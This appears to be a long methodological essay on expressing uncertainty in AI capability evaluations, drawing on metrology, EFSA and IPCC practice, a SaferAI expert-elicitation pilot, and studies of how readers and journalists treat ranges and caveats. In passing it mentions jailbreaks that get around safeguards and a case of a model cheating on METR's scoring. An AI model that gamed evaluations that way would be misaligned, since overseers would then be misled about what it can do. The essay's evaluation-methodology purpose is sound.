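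A successful jailbreak does not prove that a model is dangerous either. AISI cautions that its measure of compliance does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. If the same attack fails after a developer fixes the weakness, that shows only that the fix stops that attack. Testers need to make new attempts, and count the hours afresh, before they can report another null result.

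## Whether the gap between test and world can be given a number

An evaluator who knows the sampling error still has to decide how to account for a harness that might have raised the score, test items that may have leaked, and the difference between answering written questions and doing laboratory work. Metrologists, who study measurement, would include as much of this uncertainty as possible in one range. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts rate the probability of a claim and the evidence behind it on separate scales. Under one proposal for AI evaluations, developers would defend their assumptions in words, without quantifying them.

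### Adding everything into one range

The standard manual of metrology is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), usually known by its subtitle, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. It sorts uncertainties by how people estimate them. A Type A evaluation uses statistics from repeated observations. A Type B evaluation uses judgement, based on things like earlier data, a manufacturer's specifications or experience with similar instruments. Once both are standard deviations, the Guide treats them alike. If they are independent,

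combined standard uncertainty = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

The model's score of 83 out of 100 has a sampling error of 3.8 points. Suppose the evaluator judges that another reasonable harness could have moved the score by up to 10 points either way, and has no reason to favour any value in that range. The harness effect can then be treated as a uniform distribution, whose standard deviation is its half-width divided by √3, or 5.8 points. Combining the two errors gives √(3.8² + 5.8²) = 6.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% range of about ±13.5 points instead of ±7.4, so the reported range would be 70% to 97% instead of 76% to 90%.

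The factor of 1.96 is slightly too large here because it assumes a normal distribution, and the larger component is uniform. An exact calculation gives a range of about ±13. The mismatch would be more obvious with 10,000 items. Almost no sampling error would be left, and the evaluator believes the harness can shift the score by at most 10 points, but the formula would give ±11.3. UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), the British accreditation body's manual for laboratories, has a separate appendix for results dominated by one component that was estimated by judgement.

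The sum also shows where to spend money. Four times as many items would halve the sampling interval but shrink the combined range only from ±13.5 to ±11.9. The Guide advises collecting more data on any component estimated by judgement that contributes this much, which here means trying more harnesses. It also says that statistical estimates are not always more reliable than judgement. A standard deviation estimated from 10 observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and by the same formula one estimated from three harnesses is uncertain by about 50%.

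### Where the sum breaks down

Most of the ±13.5 comes from a number that the evaluator made up. Other evaluators could defend different ones:

| Judged harness effect (points) | Combined standard uncertainty (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | ±7.4 |
| ±5 | 4.8 | ±9.4 |
| ±10 | 6.9 | ±13.5 |
| ±20 | 12.2 | ±23.8 |

In the last row, the upper end of the range is 107%. Readers who see only "83% ± 13.5" will probably take it for a statistical result, which is why the metrologists' recommendation behind the Guide is to list every component of the uncertainty and the method used for each.

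A one-sided error needs different treatment. If the evaluator thinks a better harness would add between 0 and 10 points, a symmetrical ±10 is wrong because it also extends the range downwards. The Guide recommends moving the estimate to the middle of the believed range and using the remaining half-width, which gives 88% ± 9.4, or about 79% to 97%. The arithmetic is sound, but the evaluator then has to report a score the model never achieved. The correction also needs an upper limit, which elicitation rarely provides. GPT-4 Turbo's score for buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71% in one attempt with the Naptime harness, 56 points more than a 10-point allowance would have covered.

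Sometimes the harness should be left out of the sum. In the Guide's example, a laboratory that states the length of a steel bar to the micrometre has to specify the temperature, because the bar expands as it warms, but a laboratory that states it to the millimetre can leave the temperature out. Similarly, if the claim is "83% with this harness", the choice of harness adds no uncertainty. It adds some only if the claim is about what the model scores in general. When two models run in the same harness, part of its effect is common to both and cancels when the evaluator compares them.

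Proxy gaps are harder to put a number on because the quantity of interest is on a different scale from the score. In the British medical trial, no plausible allowance for harness or sampling would have widened the range around the models' own 94.9% enough to include the results of the people using them. Nobody has a formula that turns a benchmark score into the share of failed experiments that a novice would rescue, so the uncertainty in the score can't be carried through to that share. Metrologists routinely do this kind of calculation for quantities such as the power in a resistor, because they have a physical formula relating it to voltage, resistance and temperature.

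### Asking experts for the overall uncertainty

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often has no formula either, but it still asks for numbers. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) argue that decision-makers mainly need to know the range of possible answers and how likely each is. Assessors should judge the combined effect of as many sources of doubt as they can, without having to quantify each one separately, and describe the rest in words beside the number. The number is then conditional on assumptions about the sources they left out.

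They object to relying on words partly because words are ambiguous. Two assessors can agree on "moderate uncertainty" without revealing that they have quite different probabilities in mind. Words like "negligible" can also imply a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which is for the decision-maker to make. And many decisions require comparing two quantities, such as exposure and a safe dose, so a verbal answer is unsuitable.

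The method requires a well-defined question. Benford and colleagues consider a question well defined if everyone can agree on an experiment that would settle it, even if nobody could afford to run it. "Does the model help novices?" doesn't meet that standard, but this question does: *if 100,000 novices like those in Active Site's trial spent eight weeks in the same laboratory, half of them with this model, how many percentage points higher would the success rate be in the group with the model?* An expert might answer "between −2 and +10, with 90% probability". In choosing that range, the expert can account for the small size of the existing trial, the age of the models it used and anything else they know about.

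Benford and colleagues answer many objections, including the complaint that subjective judgement is unscientific. They reply that all scientific assessment involves judgement, even when the data are good. They say experts who find a range too precise should widen it. They accept that no probability is possible when there really is no evidence, but add that no scientific conclusion is possible then either. These replies establish that experts can nearly always produce a number, but not that the number is any good. The gain in percentage points that experts forecast before Active Site's trial fell well outside the trial's interval.

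### From benchmark tasks to the chance of an attack

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried using expert judgement in place of the missing formula. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot study in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The study is based on one scenario, in which a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware and steals data or money. They divided the scenario into six components: the number of such groups, their attempts per year, the chances of success at three successive stages, and the damage from a successful attack.

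The pilot covered only the malware stage. Professional forecasters in another study had given the group a 25% chance of succeeding at this stage without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, ranging from one that the fastest human team solved in 7 minutes to one that took five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Each expert made an estimate alone, discussed it in one of two discussion groups, and revised it.

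The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and to 40–65% for a model that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks. The ranges hide a clean split. For the fourth task, which took the fastest team about four hours, the individual answers were:

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The mean of the final answers is 48%, which none of the five experts believed. Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but widened the gap between the groups from 18 points to 25. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated puzzles are weak evidence about real malware, where many problems interact, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Group A's average uplift over the 25% baseline was about four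 times group B's.

Murray and colleagues suggest that group B's answers might serve as a conservative lower bound, but the lower of two opinions can still be too high. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading what was asked. Participants had 15 minutes per task. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. Experts also asked how well defended the company was and whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, a difference that can be large for an agent.

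The estimate also assumes that the criminals can access the model's abilities, either through a jailbreak or by having its weights. A full risk estimate would need the probability of that access, and the other five components. Uncertainty grows quickly when components are multiplied. If six components are each uncertain by a factor of two either way, and their errors are independent, applying the root-sum-of-squares rule to their logarithms gives a product uncertain by a factor of about 5.5. If all six are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 64.

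*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's fuller account of the approach, addresses some of these faults. Experts give a best guess and their own confidence interval, using a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence, and they do this in two rounds over a longer period. A model often contains tens of parameters, and each needs an estimate for each of five levels of AI capability. Nuclear regulators use expert elicitation in a similar way, but that precedent supports the procedure more than the estimates, because AI-enabled attacks have a much shorter track record against which to check them.

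The pilot's most useful result may be the disagreement. More sampling on Cybench would not settle whether solving puzzles predicts the ability to do real malware work, and Murray and colleagues say that building more such puzzles won't help. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift trials.

### Separate scales for probability and evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets its authors decline to give a probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two measures. Likelihood is a probability expressed in fixed terms. Confidence is a verbal rating of whether a finding is valid, on five levels from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far the evidence and the experts agree. Under the guidance, readers should not interpret confidence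 as a probability. One purpose of the guidance was to make the three working groups consistent, since they had described uncertainty in three different ways in the previous assessment (IPCC, *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, 2017).

US intelligence agencies make a similar division. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, has seven bands of likelihood and a separate idea of confidence, which concerns the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. The two bodies attach different numbers to the same words:

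| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A 60% chance that a model exceeds a safety threshold is "likely" under ICD 203 and "about as likely as not" at the IPCC, so an evaluator who uses either vocabulary has to print the numbers too, however readers interpret the words. In the IPCC guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a stated probability range to these terms when there is enough information for one.

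ICD 203 also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". NIU (2024), a critique from the US National Intelligence University that uses information up to 2019, reports that senior readers had complained about sentences that mixed the two. Separating them in 2015 did not solve the problem, and most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

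According to the critique, this stems from the idea itself, because the facts that determine a probability also determine how much confidence it deserves. An AI developer could write: *The model almost certainly gives novices no uplift. We have low confidence in this judgement.* The sentences follow the rule, but together they make no sense, because weak evidence can't justify "almost certainly". EFSA's approach avoids the contradiction by having experts account for weak evidence in the probability itself.

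A single probability still doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one agent has succeeded in 500 of 1,000 attempts at a task and another has never tried it. An evaluator might give each a 50% chance of succeeding on the next attempt. If each then made 20 attempts, the first estimate would barely change, but the second could move close to 0% or 100%. A confidence rating lets readers distinguish the two cases. The IPCC guidance also bars authors from using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

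In an AI evaluation, the likelihood and confidence scales work best when each rating applies to a specific claim. For the model that scored 83 out of 100, the evaluator could write that its accuracy on similar questions is very likely between 74% and 89%, with high confidence if the questions are sound and have not leaked. The claim that the model would help a novice with lab work might get "low confidence" and no likelihood rating. This is honest, but it does not indicate the direction of the probable error, so the evaluator still has to state it in a specific caveat.

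### Defending the assumptions in words

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators ask developers for reasons instead of ratings. Developers who argue from evaluations that a model is safe would publish the assumptions behind the argument and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. For any existing model, the three assumptions are that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways it could cause harm, that their proxy tasks are valid, and that they have brought out its full abilities. Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions, including that warning signs appear early enough for someone to act on them.

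They count a proxy as valid only if a model that fails it is also unable to do the dangerous task. The invented troubleshooting test would probably not meet this standard, because a model that did badly on written questions might still rescue experiments by looking at photographs or asking the user what happened. Stating the assumption this way makes the weakness clear faster than a wider interval would.

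Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about existing models where the danger is human misuse, since evaluators can try to match what attackers know. They see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation or valid proxies for models acting on their own. Under their proposal, regulators could forbid further development of high-risk systems until the justifications were adequate. This is the most contestable part of the proposal, because by their own account it could stop such development now. A regulator who rejects it could still require developers to list their assumptions.

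The proposal still needs a number, because it would halt development unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability", and somebody has to decide whether that means 90% or 99.9%. Groups A and B in SaferAI's pilot would presumably have disagreed about whether Cybench is a valid proxy, and a regulator could not have determined from a written justification which group to believe.

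Parts of the idea are already in use elsewhere. ICD 203 directs analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and to explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluation results hold outside the test, but this is a narrower demand than a published list with the power to halt development.

### Choosing a range, scenarios or words

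The IPCC guidance contains a ladder that evaluators could adapt. How precisely authors express a finding depends on what they know about the quantity:

| What is known | What the IPCC guidance asks for | Example from AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or poorly understood | A description of evidence and agreement | Success rate of attackers who adapt |
| Direction only | Confidence if possible, with reasons | Effect of harnesses nobody has tried |
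| Order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, with assumptions | Worst failure rate forecast from a small test |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible | Score across several tested harnesses |
| Probability of an event | A likelihood, with assumptions | Chance that accuracy on similar items exceeds 25% |
| A full distribution | Percentiles or a graph | Accuracy on similar items |

A combined range suits errors that are on the same scale as the score, can go in either direction, and have been at least roughly measured. Errors from prompt wording and the choice of grader often qualify, because evaluators can vary both and calculate the variance in scores. Harness error qualifies if the evaluator has tried several harnesses and the claim is about a typical one. If the claim is about the best harness, this error can only lower the score and has no known limit, so a lower bound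 with a specific caveat is better.

Some uncertainty is between distinct possibilities, and averaging them produces a figure that describes none of them. METR handled GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating well by publishing a separate time horizon for each scoring rule instead of one blended estimate. Similarly, when nobody knows how many test items leaked into the training data, an evaluator can report the accuracy on unseen items for two or three assumed shares of leaked items. SaferAI could also have reported its experts' estimates of 33% and 58% separately, each with the argument for it. Separate values like these need a warning that they are not equally probable and that the truth may lie outside them.

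Words have to carry the doubt when nothing connects the score to the quantity of interest, or when the experts who supply the connection disagree about whether the test is relevant at all. One result may need all three forms. For the invented troubleshooting test, an evaluator could write:

*The model would answer 70% to 85% of similar questions correctly (95% interval, sampling error only). If it had seen one question in ten during training and answered all of those correctly, it got 76% of the others right. We cannot estimate how many failed experiments it would help a novice rescue. We expect the share to be lower than either figure, because our questions supplied observations that a novice might miss.*

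## How readers respond to ranges, hedges and caveats

A statement that combines an interval, a what-if calculation and a verbal caveat helps only if readers notice each part and draw roughly the right conclusion from it. Developers may also worry that admitting doubt will make people distrust the whole report. Psychologists have studied how people interpret stated uncertainty and whether it reduces their trust, but they used unemployment figures, Covid-19 statistics and health news, not AI evaluations, so their results are indirect evidence of how people respond to system cards.

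### A range compared with a vague statement

In the first of five experiments published in 2020, van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some participants saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"). A third group saw the estimate with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much, from 1 to 7, they trusted it and the people who wrote the report.

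| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Adding a range or a vague statement made the number seem more uncertain, but only the vague statement significantly reduced trust. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.43 to a gain of 0.01, so a small loss is quite possible. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, they did find a small loss of 0.15 standard deviations from a range, compared with 0.55 from a vague statement. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. Admitting uncertainty never significantly increased trust in the number or the source.

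The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union, and a sample of 1,050 adults that matched the British population by age, sex and region. People with negative views of immigration trusted the official figure less whichever version they read, but they reacted to the added uncertainty much as others did. If this carries over to AI, enthusiasts and sceptics may differ in how much they trust a developer's score but respond similarly to an interval around it.

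The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw a story that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%" or as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people in the final sample, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (3.56 against 3.31) and had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had chosen to take part, about three-quarters were men, and they already rated the statisticians highly. The test also left out the vague statement, which had reduced trust the most in the earlier online experiments.

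Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Some saw only that figure, some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others also saw a vague statement of uncertainty. On a seven-point scale, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague statement by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly reduced trust in the people who produced the number, by 0.12 points. With a sample this large, differences too small to matter to a communicator can be statistically significant.

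### Readers may not react to the width

In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, 877 people read the unemployment estimate with no stated uncertainty, with the original range, with a range half or twice as wide, or with a matching phrase ("slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower). The size of the stated uncertainty had no significant effect on how uncertain readers thought the number was, but the result was close to the usual threshold (P = 0.055), so there may be a small effect that this experiment could not establish.

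Each participant saw only one version and probably couldn't tell whether a range of 142,000 people is wide for an unemployment figure. People who compared two ranges might respond differently. The researchers conclude that communicators need to put the degree of uncertainty in context. For the invented troubleshooting test, "70% to 85%" probably means more to a reader who also learns that the experts' average of 75% lies inside it.

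The three ranges also came from the same data. The original was a 95% confidence interval, the narrow one a 68% interval and the wide one a 99.99% interval, but the text shown to participants did not state these levels. The narrow range corresponds to the unlabelled one-standard-error bars on many AI charts. Across the numerical and verbal versions combined, participants trusted the number slightly more when the stated uncertainty was small than when it was the original size (4.06 against 3.75). A developer who plots short, unlabelled bars might therefore gain a little trust without better evidence. However, trust in the versions with the greatest uncertainty did not differ significantly from either, so the results do not show trust falling steadily as stated uncertainty grows.

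Some readers may not register a range at all. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, 2,309 people in the UK read either an estimate of current daily deaths from Covid-19 or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. People who saw this wide range rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw the single figure (3.94 against 3.99), and the range did not reduce trust. The vague statement of uncertainty made the forecast seem more uncertain and reduced trust.

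This complicates the advice to prefer ranges because they preserve trust. A range could preserve trust because readers appreciate its precision or because they skip it. An exploratory analysis by van der Bles and colleagues suggests that stating uncertainty lowers trust by making the number seem more uncertain. If so, a range that nobody notices would not lower trust. Van der Bles and colleagues also point out that people who had never thought of a figure as uncertain may reasonably trust it less once they learn that it is.

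When a national statistics office has a sound estimate, it is good if disclosing the uncertainty leaves readers' trust unchanged. That outcome is worse for an evaluator who suspects that a fifth of the test items leaked, because readers should trust that score less. A better experiment for AI evaluations would test whether readers' conclusions match the evidence, for example whether they still believe that the model "outperforms experts" after seeing the interval, and whether the evidence supports that belief.

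### "Estimated", "around" and "likely"

Writers often hedge with a single word. The third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues compared eight versions of a news item about a fall in unemployment, with 1,200 participants. Compared with the plain figure of 116,000, the other seven versions had these effects:

| Wording | Number seemed more uncertain | Trust in the number fell significantly |
|---|---|---|
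| "an estimated 116,000" | No | No |
| 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000) | Yes | No |
| 116,000 (±99,000) | Yes | Yes |
| "an estimated 116,000 (±99,000)" | Yes | Yes |
| Between 17,000 and 215,000, with no single estimate | Yes | Yes |
| 116,000, with "some uncertainty" around it | Yes | Yes |
| 116,000, with "a range" around it, not given | Yes | No |

The word "estimated" had no detectable effect on its own, and neither did "around" in the migration experiment. On the BBC website, the version with only "estimated" did not differ significantly from the plain figure. A developer who writes that a model scored "around 78%" is being accurate, but most readers will probably understand it the same way as "78%".

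The range and the ± version give the same information, but only the ± version significantly reduced trust. However, trust in the two versions differed by about 0.4 points, less than the roughly 0.46 needed for a significant difference between any two versions. In the migration experiment, neither format significantly reduced trust. The evidence that a range with a central estimate works better than a vague statement is much stronger than the evidence that it works better than a ± sign.

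Readers do notice probability words, but they disagree about what the words mean. Van der Bles and colleagues reviewed earlier research and report that people vary considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies define "likely" differently, and readers who have seen neither definition will use their own.

Numbers reduce this ambiguity without removing it. According to the same review, people's prior beliefs about climate change and American gun laws affected how they thought values were distributed within a numerical range. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, with an estimate of 12. Someone who expects rapid progress might consider 60 hours quite probable while a sceptic might favour six, even if both read the endpoints correctly. The central estimate gives readers some guidance, which may be one reason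 to keep it.

### Caveats that name a limitation

The vague statement, "could be somewhat higher or lower", did badly in these experiments, but it described the same uncertainty as the range without giving its size. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that this wording was ambiguous, and they advise communicators not to replace a known range with a general remark about uncertainty.

That advice does not extend to caveats about a proxy task, such as a warning that the questions supplied observations a novice might miss. This warning has no numerical version. It expresses indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence, and both sets of experiments tested only direct uncertainty. Dropping the warning and keeping only the interval because "readers trust numbers more than words" would misuse the results.

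Two earlier experiments that Kerr and colleagues describe suggest that the content of a verbal caveat may affect trust. In one, telling people that experts were not exactly sure how well a flu vaccine would work reduced trust in the communicators. In the other, telling people that an estimate of Britain's economic output would probably be revised as new information arrived had no effect on trust in the source. The second caveat gave a reason for the uncertainty and described what would happen next. But the experiments also differed in subject, and illness may worry people more than economic output does, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of giving a reason.

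*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing the kind of caveat an evaluator needs. Participants read short science stories with no caveat, a general one or a specific one. One story reported that testosterone reduces empathy, based on a test in which volunteers inferred people's feelings from photographs of their eyes. The general caveat said that the scientists wanted more research before generalizing. The specific one added that the task was simple and missed other components of "mind reading", which effectively makes it a proxy-task caveat.

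Across the first three experiments, readers judged stories with caveats to be more cautious, and no less interesting or comprehensible. This is encouraging for developers who fear that caveats will put readers off, but it does not establish that readers understood the limitation. Participants in the first experiment rated how confident the researchers seemed, and a reader could rate them as cautious without realizing that the photographs tested only part of empathy. Bott and colleagues suggest that phrases like "further research" may signal caution even to people who do not understand what follows. If so, a general caveat would convey some of the caution that a specific one does, but it would not tell readers which conclusion to avoid.

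Research on corrections gives another reason for doubt. In the experiments that Bott and colleagues review, people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire and then, a few sentences later, that the closet was empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause. Readers of a system card have to make a similar revision if they first read that a model "outperforms experts" and later that its lead is within sampling error. Bott and colleagues asked their questions immediately after each story, so their results also don't show whether the sense of caution lasts.

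### From the press release to the news

Most people will meet an AI evaluation through somebody else's account of it. Health research offers the best-documented comparison, because researchers can follow a claim from the journal article to the press release and on to the news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, did this for 462 press releases from 20 British universities and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than anything in the peer-reviewed paper. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the exercise with later releases. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated:

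| Type of claim | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect, from correlational data | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Humans, from animal or cell research | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

The results in the first two rows hardly changed, but the link for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect this is because of their own definition, which counts a journalist as exaggerating for adding a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate. For the other two types, stories seldom went beyond the paper unless the press release already had. A much larger analysis also casts doubt on the idea that journalists routinely inflate findings. The University of Michigan's *Journalists tend to temper, not exaggerate, scientific claims, U-M study shows* describes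 a comparison of nearly 129,000 news stories with the papers they covered. A computer model trained to match human judgements rated how certain each claim sounded.

News stories are also more likely to include a caveat when the press release does. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, combined the university releases with others from leading journals, giving 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. Only about one relevant release in seven contained a caveat. When a release qualified a causal claim, 46% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. For advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%. More than half of the stories therefore omitted a caveat even when the release included one. The results section gives odds ratios of 7.6 for causal claims and 9.5 for advice, which fit these percentages,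 although the abstract gives 9.5 and 9.6. As with AISI's laboratory protocols, the odds ratios sound larger than the roughly fivefold difference in proportions.

The researchers found no sign that caveats reduced news coverage. Releases with a caveat about causation were more likely to appear in the news than those without (63% against 47%). Releases with a caveat about advice were less likely to appear (48% against 56%), but only 29 releases had one, and the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 12. The study is therefore weak evidence that caveats about advice do not reduce coverage. It is also correlational. Press officers may add caveats more often to exciting research, or journalists who care about limitations may choose releases with caveats and would have found the limitations anyway.

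*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial in which nine British press offices sent in 312 draft releases. For about half of the releases, chosen at random, the researchers proposed a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. For an observational study, they might write that the data could not establish that wine had caused the extra cancers. Such a sentence is specific because it identifies both the weakness and the conclusion that readers should not draw.

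| Comparison | News stories with such a statement | Releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers proposed a statement | 15% | 53% |
| They did not | 10% | 56% |
| Published release contained a statement | 20% | 66% |
| It did not | Under 1% | 52% |

The first two rows preserve the randomization, and neither difference between them is significant. The trial was a weak test because press offices accepted only 59% of the proposed statements, and some releases in the other groups already had one. The last two rows compare the releases as journalists received them. They suggest that such a statement almost never appears in the news unless the release supplies it, but this comparison is again correlational. Even when the release included the statement, four stories in five left it out.

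Adams and colleagues also proposed changes to the claims themselves, so that a release about correlational data would say that wine "may increase" cancer risk instead of "increases" it. In the randomized comparison, headlines matched the strength of the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had proposed such changes and 52% when they had not, a small but significant difference. Nearly all of the improvement came from releases for which they proposed both the rewording and the separate statement. The trial therefore gives only modest evidence that a qualification survives better when it is built into the claim than when it appears in a later sentence.

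Other evidence on coverage is mixed. In the fourth experiment by Bott and colleagues, journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases to publish. Caveats made no difference to their choices, and the students rarely mentioned one as a reason for rejecting a release. But Bott and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which releases with caveats got slightly less coverage. Bratton and colleagues report that the same Dutch research found exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.04. A developer can reasonably expect a caveat to reduce coverage only slightly, if at all.

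Announcements of new models play a similar role to these press releases. For example, news outlets repeated OpenAI's mismatched comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores. Health press offices seem able to change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found unsupported causal claims in 28% of the releases it checked from early 2014 and 13% of those from early 2015, after the first exaggeration study had attracted wide attention. However, the rate had been 19% in 2011, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

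Including a caveat in a news story does not ensure that anyone reads it. Press officers interviewed for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* cared that caveats were present but not necessarily where they appeared, although journalists have often said that the public is unlikely to read a whole article. In the first experiment by Bott and colleagues, the caveat always came last, but the participants were paid to read short texts, whereas people skimming the news on their phones may stop well before the end.

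## Attaching the interval and the caveat to the claim

Several published standards specify which qualifications an evaluation report should include, but most let developers put them on a page that few readers will reach.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover the number of items, the exact model version, the safeguards in force during the test, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and a description of any human experts used for comparison. Under the last group of criteria, on interpretation, developers should connect their conclusions to the evidence, state "falsification" conditions (results that would have led them to a different conclusion) and mention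 any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

A report can meet nearly all of these criteria and still mislead people who read only its summary. An interval on page 80 satisfies the criterion on uncertainty even if the summary gives a single figure. The criterion on connecting conclusions to evidence comes closest to governing placement. STREAM also has a three-page template, which should at least keep the details of each evaluation together. McCaslin and colleagues say they are judging the reporting, not the tests.

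ISED proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals, and that evaluators also state the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limitations and any conflict of interest. It recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. These levels determine who sees a caveat, but not whether it appears next to the claim it qualifies.

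NIST's voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, includes a part on analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments on the initial draft until March 2026, and the International Network's guidance still linked to that draft in July. The Network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits which claims the results can support. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret the results. The validity requirements in the European Union's code of practice apply to the evidence, so a developer can meet them and still overstate the results in a summary.

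Evaluation Cards, the public database that Reuel and colleagues built, attaches each warning to a particular score. In their example, the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH is traced to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of that benchmark, in a collection of results from Artificial Analysis. If the record lacks the settings that a second team would need to reproduce the score, the warning applies to that model and that score, not to every result labeled MATH. But the warning appears only in the database, so people who copy the claim from a system card copy it without the warning.

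### What evaluators report

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the three developers met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, but individual evaluations met far fewer. The best-documented evaluation in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented one in the Gemini card met 5 of 19. None of the developers stated what result would have changed their conclusions about the model's capabilities.

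On the virology troubleshooting test, Google DeepMind's system card gave labelled confidence intervals but left out the human experts' score. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards gave the experts' score but no labelled intervals. A reader needs both to judge whether a model beats experts.

The Opus 4 system card also included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons, but no sample question. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether it tested recall or planning. Readers also needed an interval, because with only 33 questions, a score of about 50% has a Wilson interval of roughly 34% to 66%.

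These system cards were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers probably reported less. All three came out before STREAM, and practice may have improved since. But for the typical benchmark, the 2026 database in Evaluation Cards contained only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the developers had filled in none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database did not capture.

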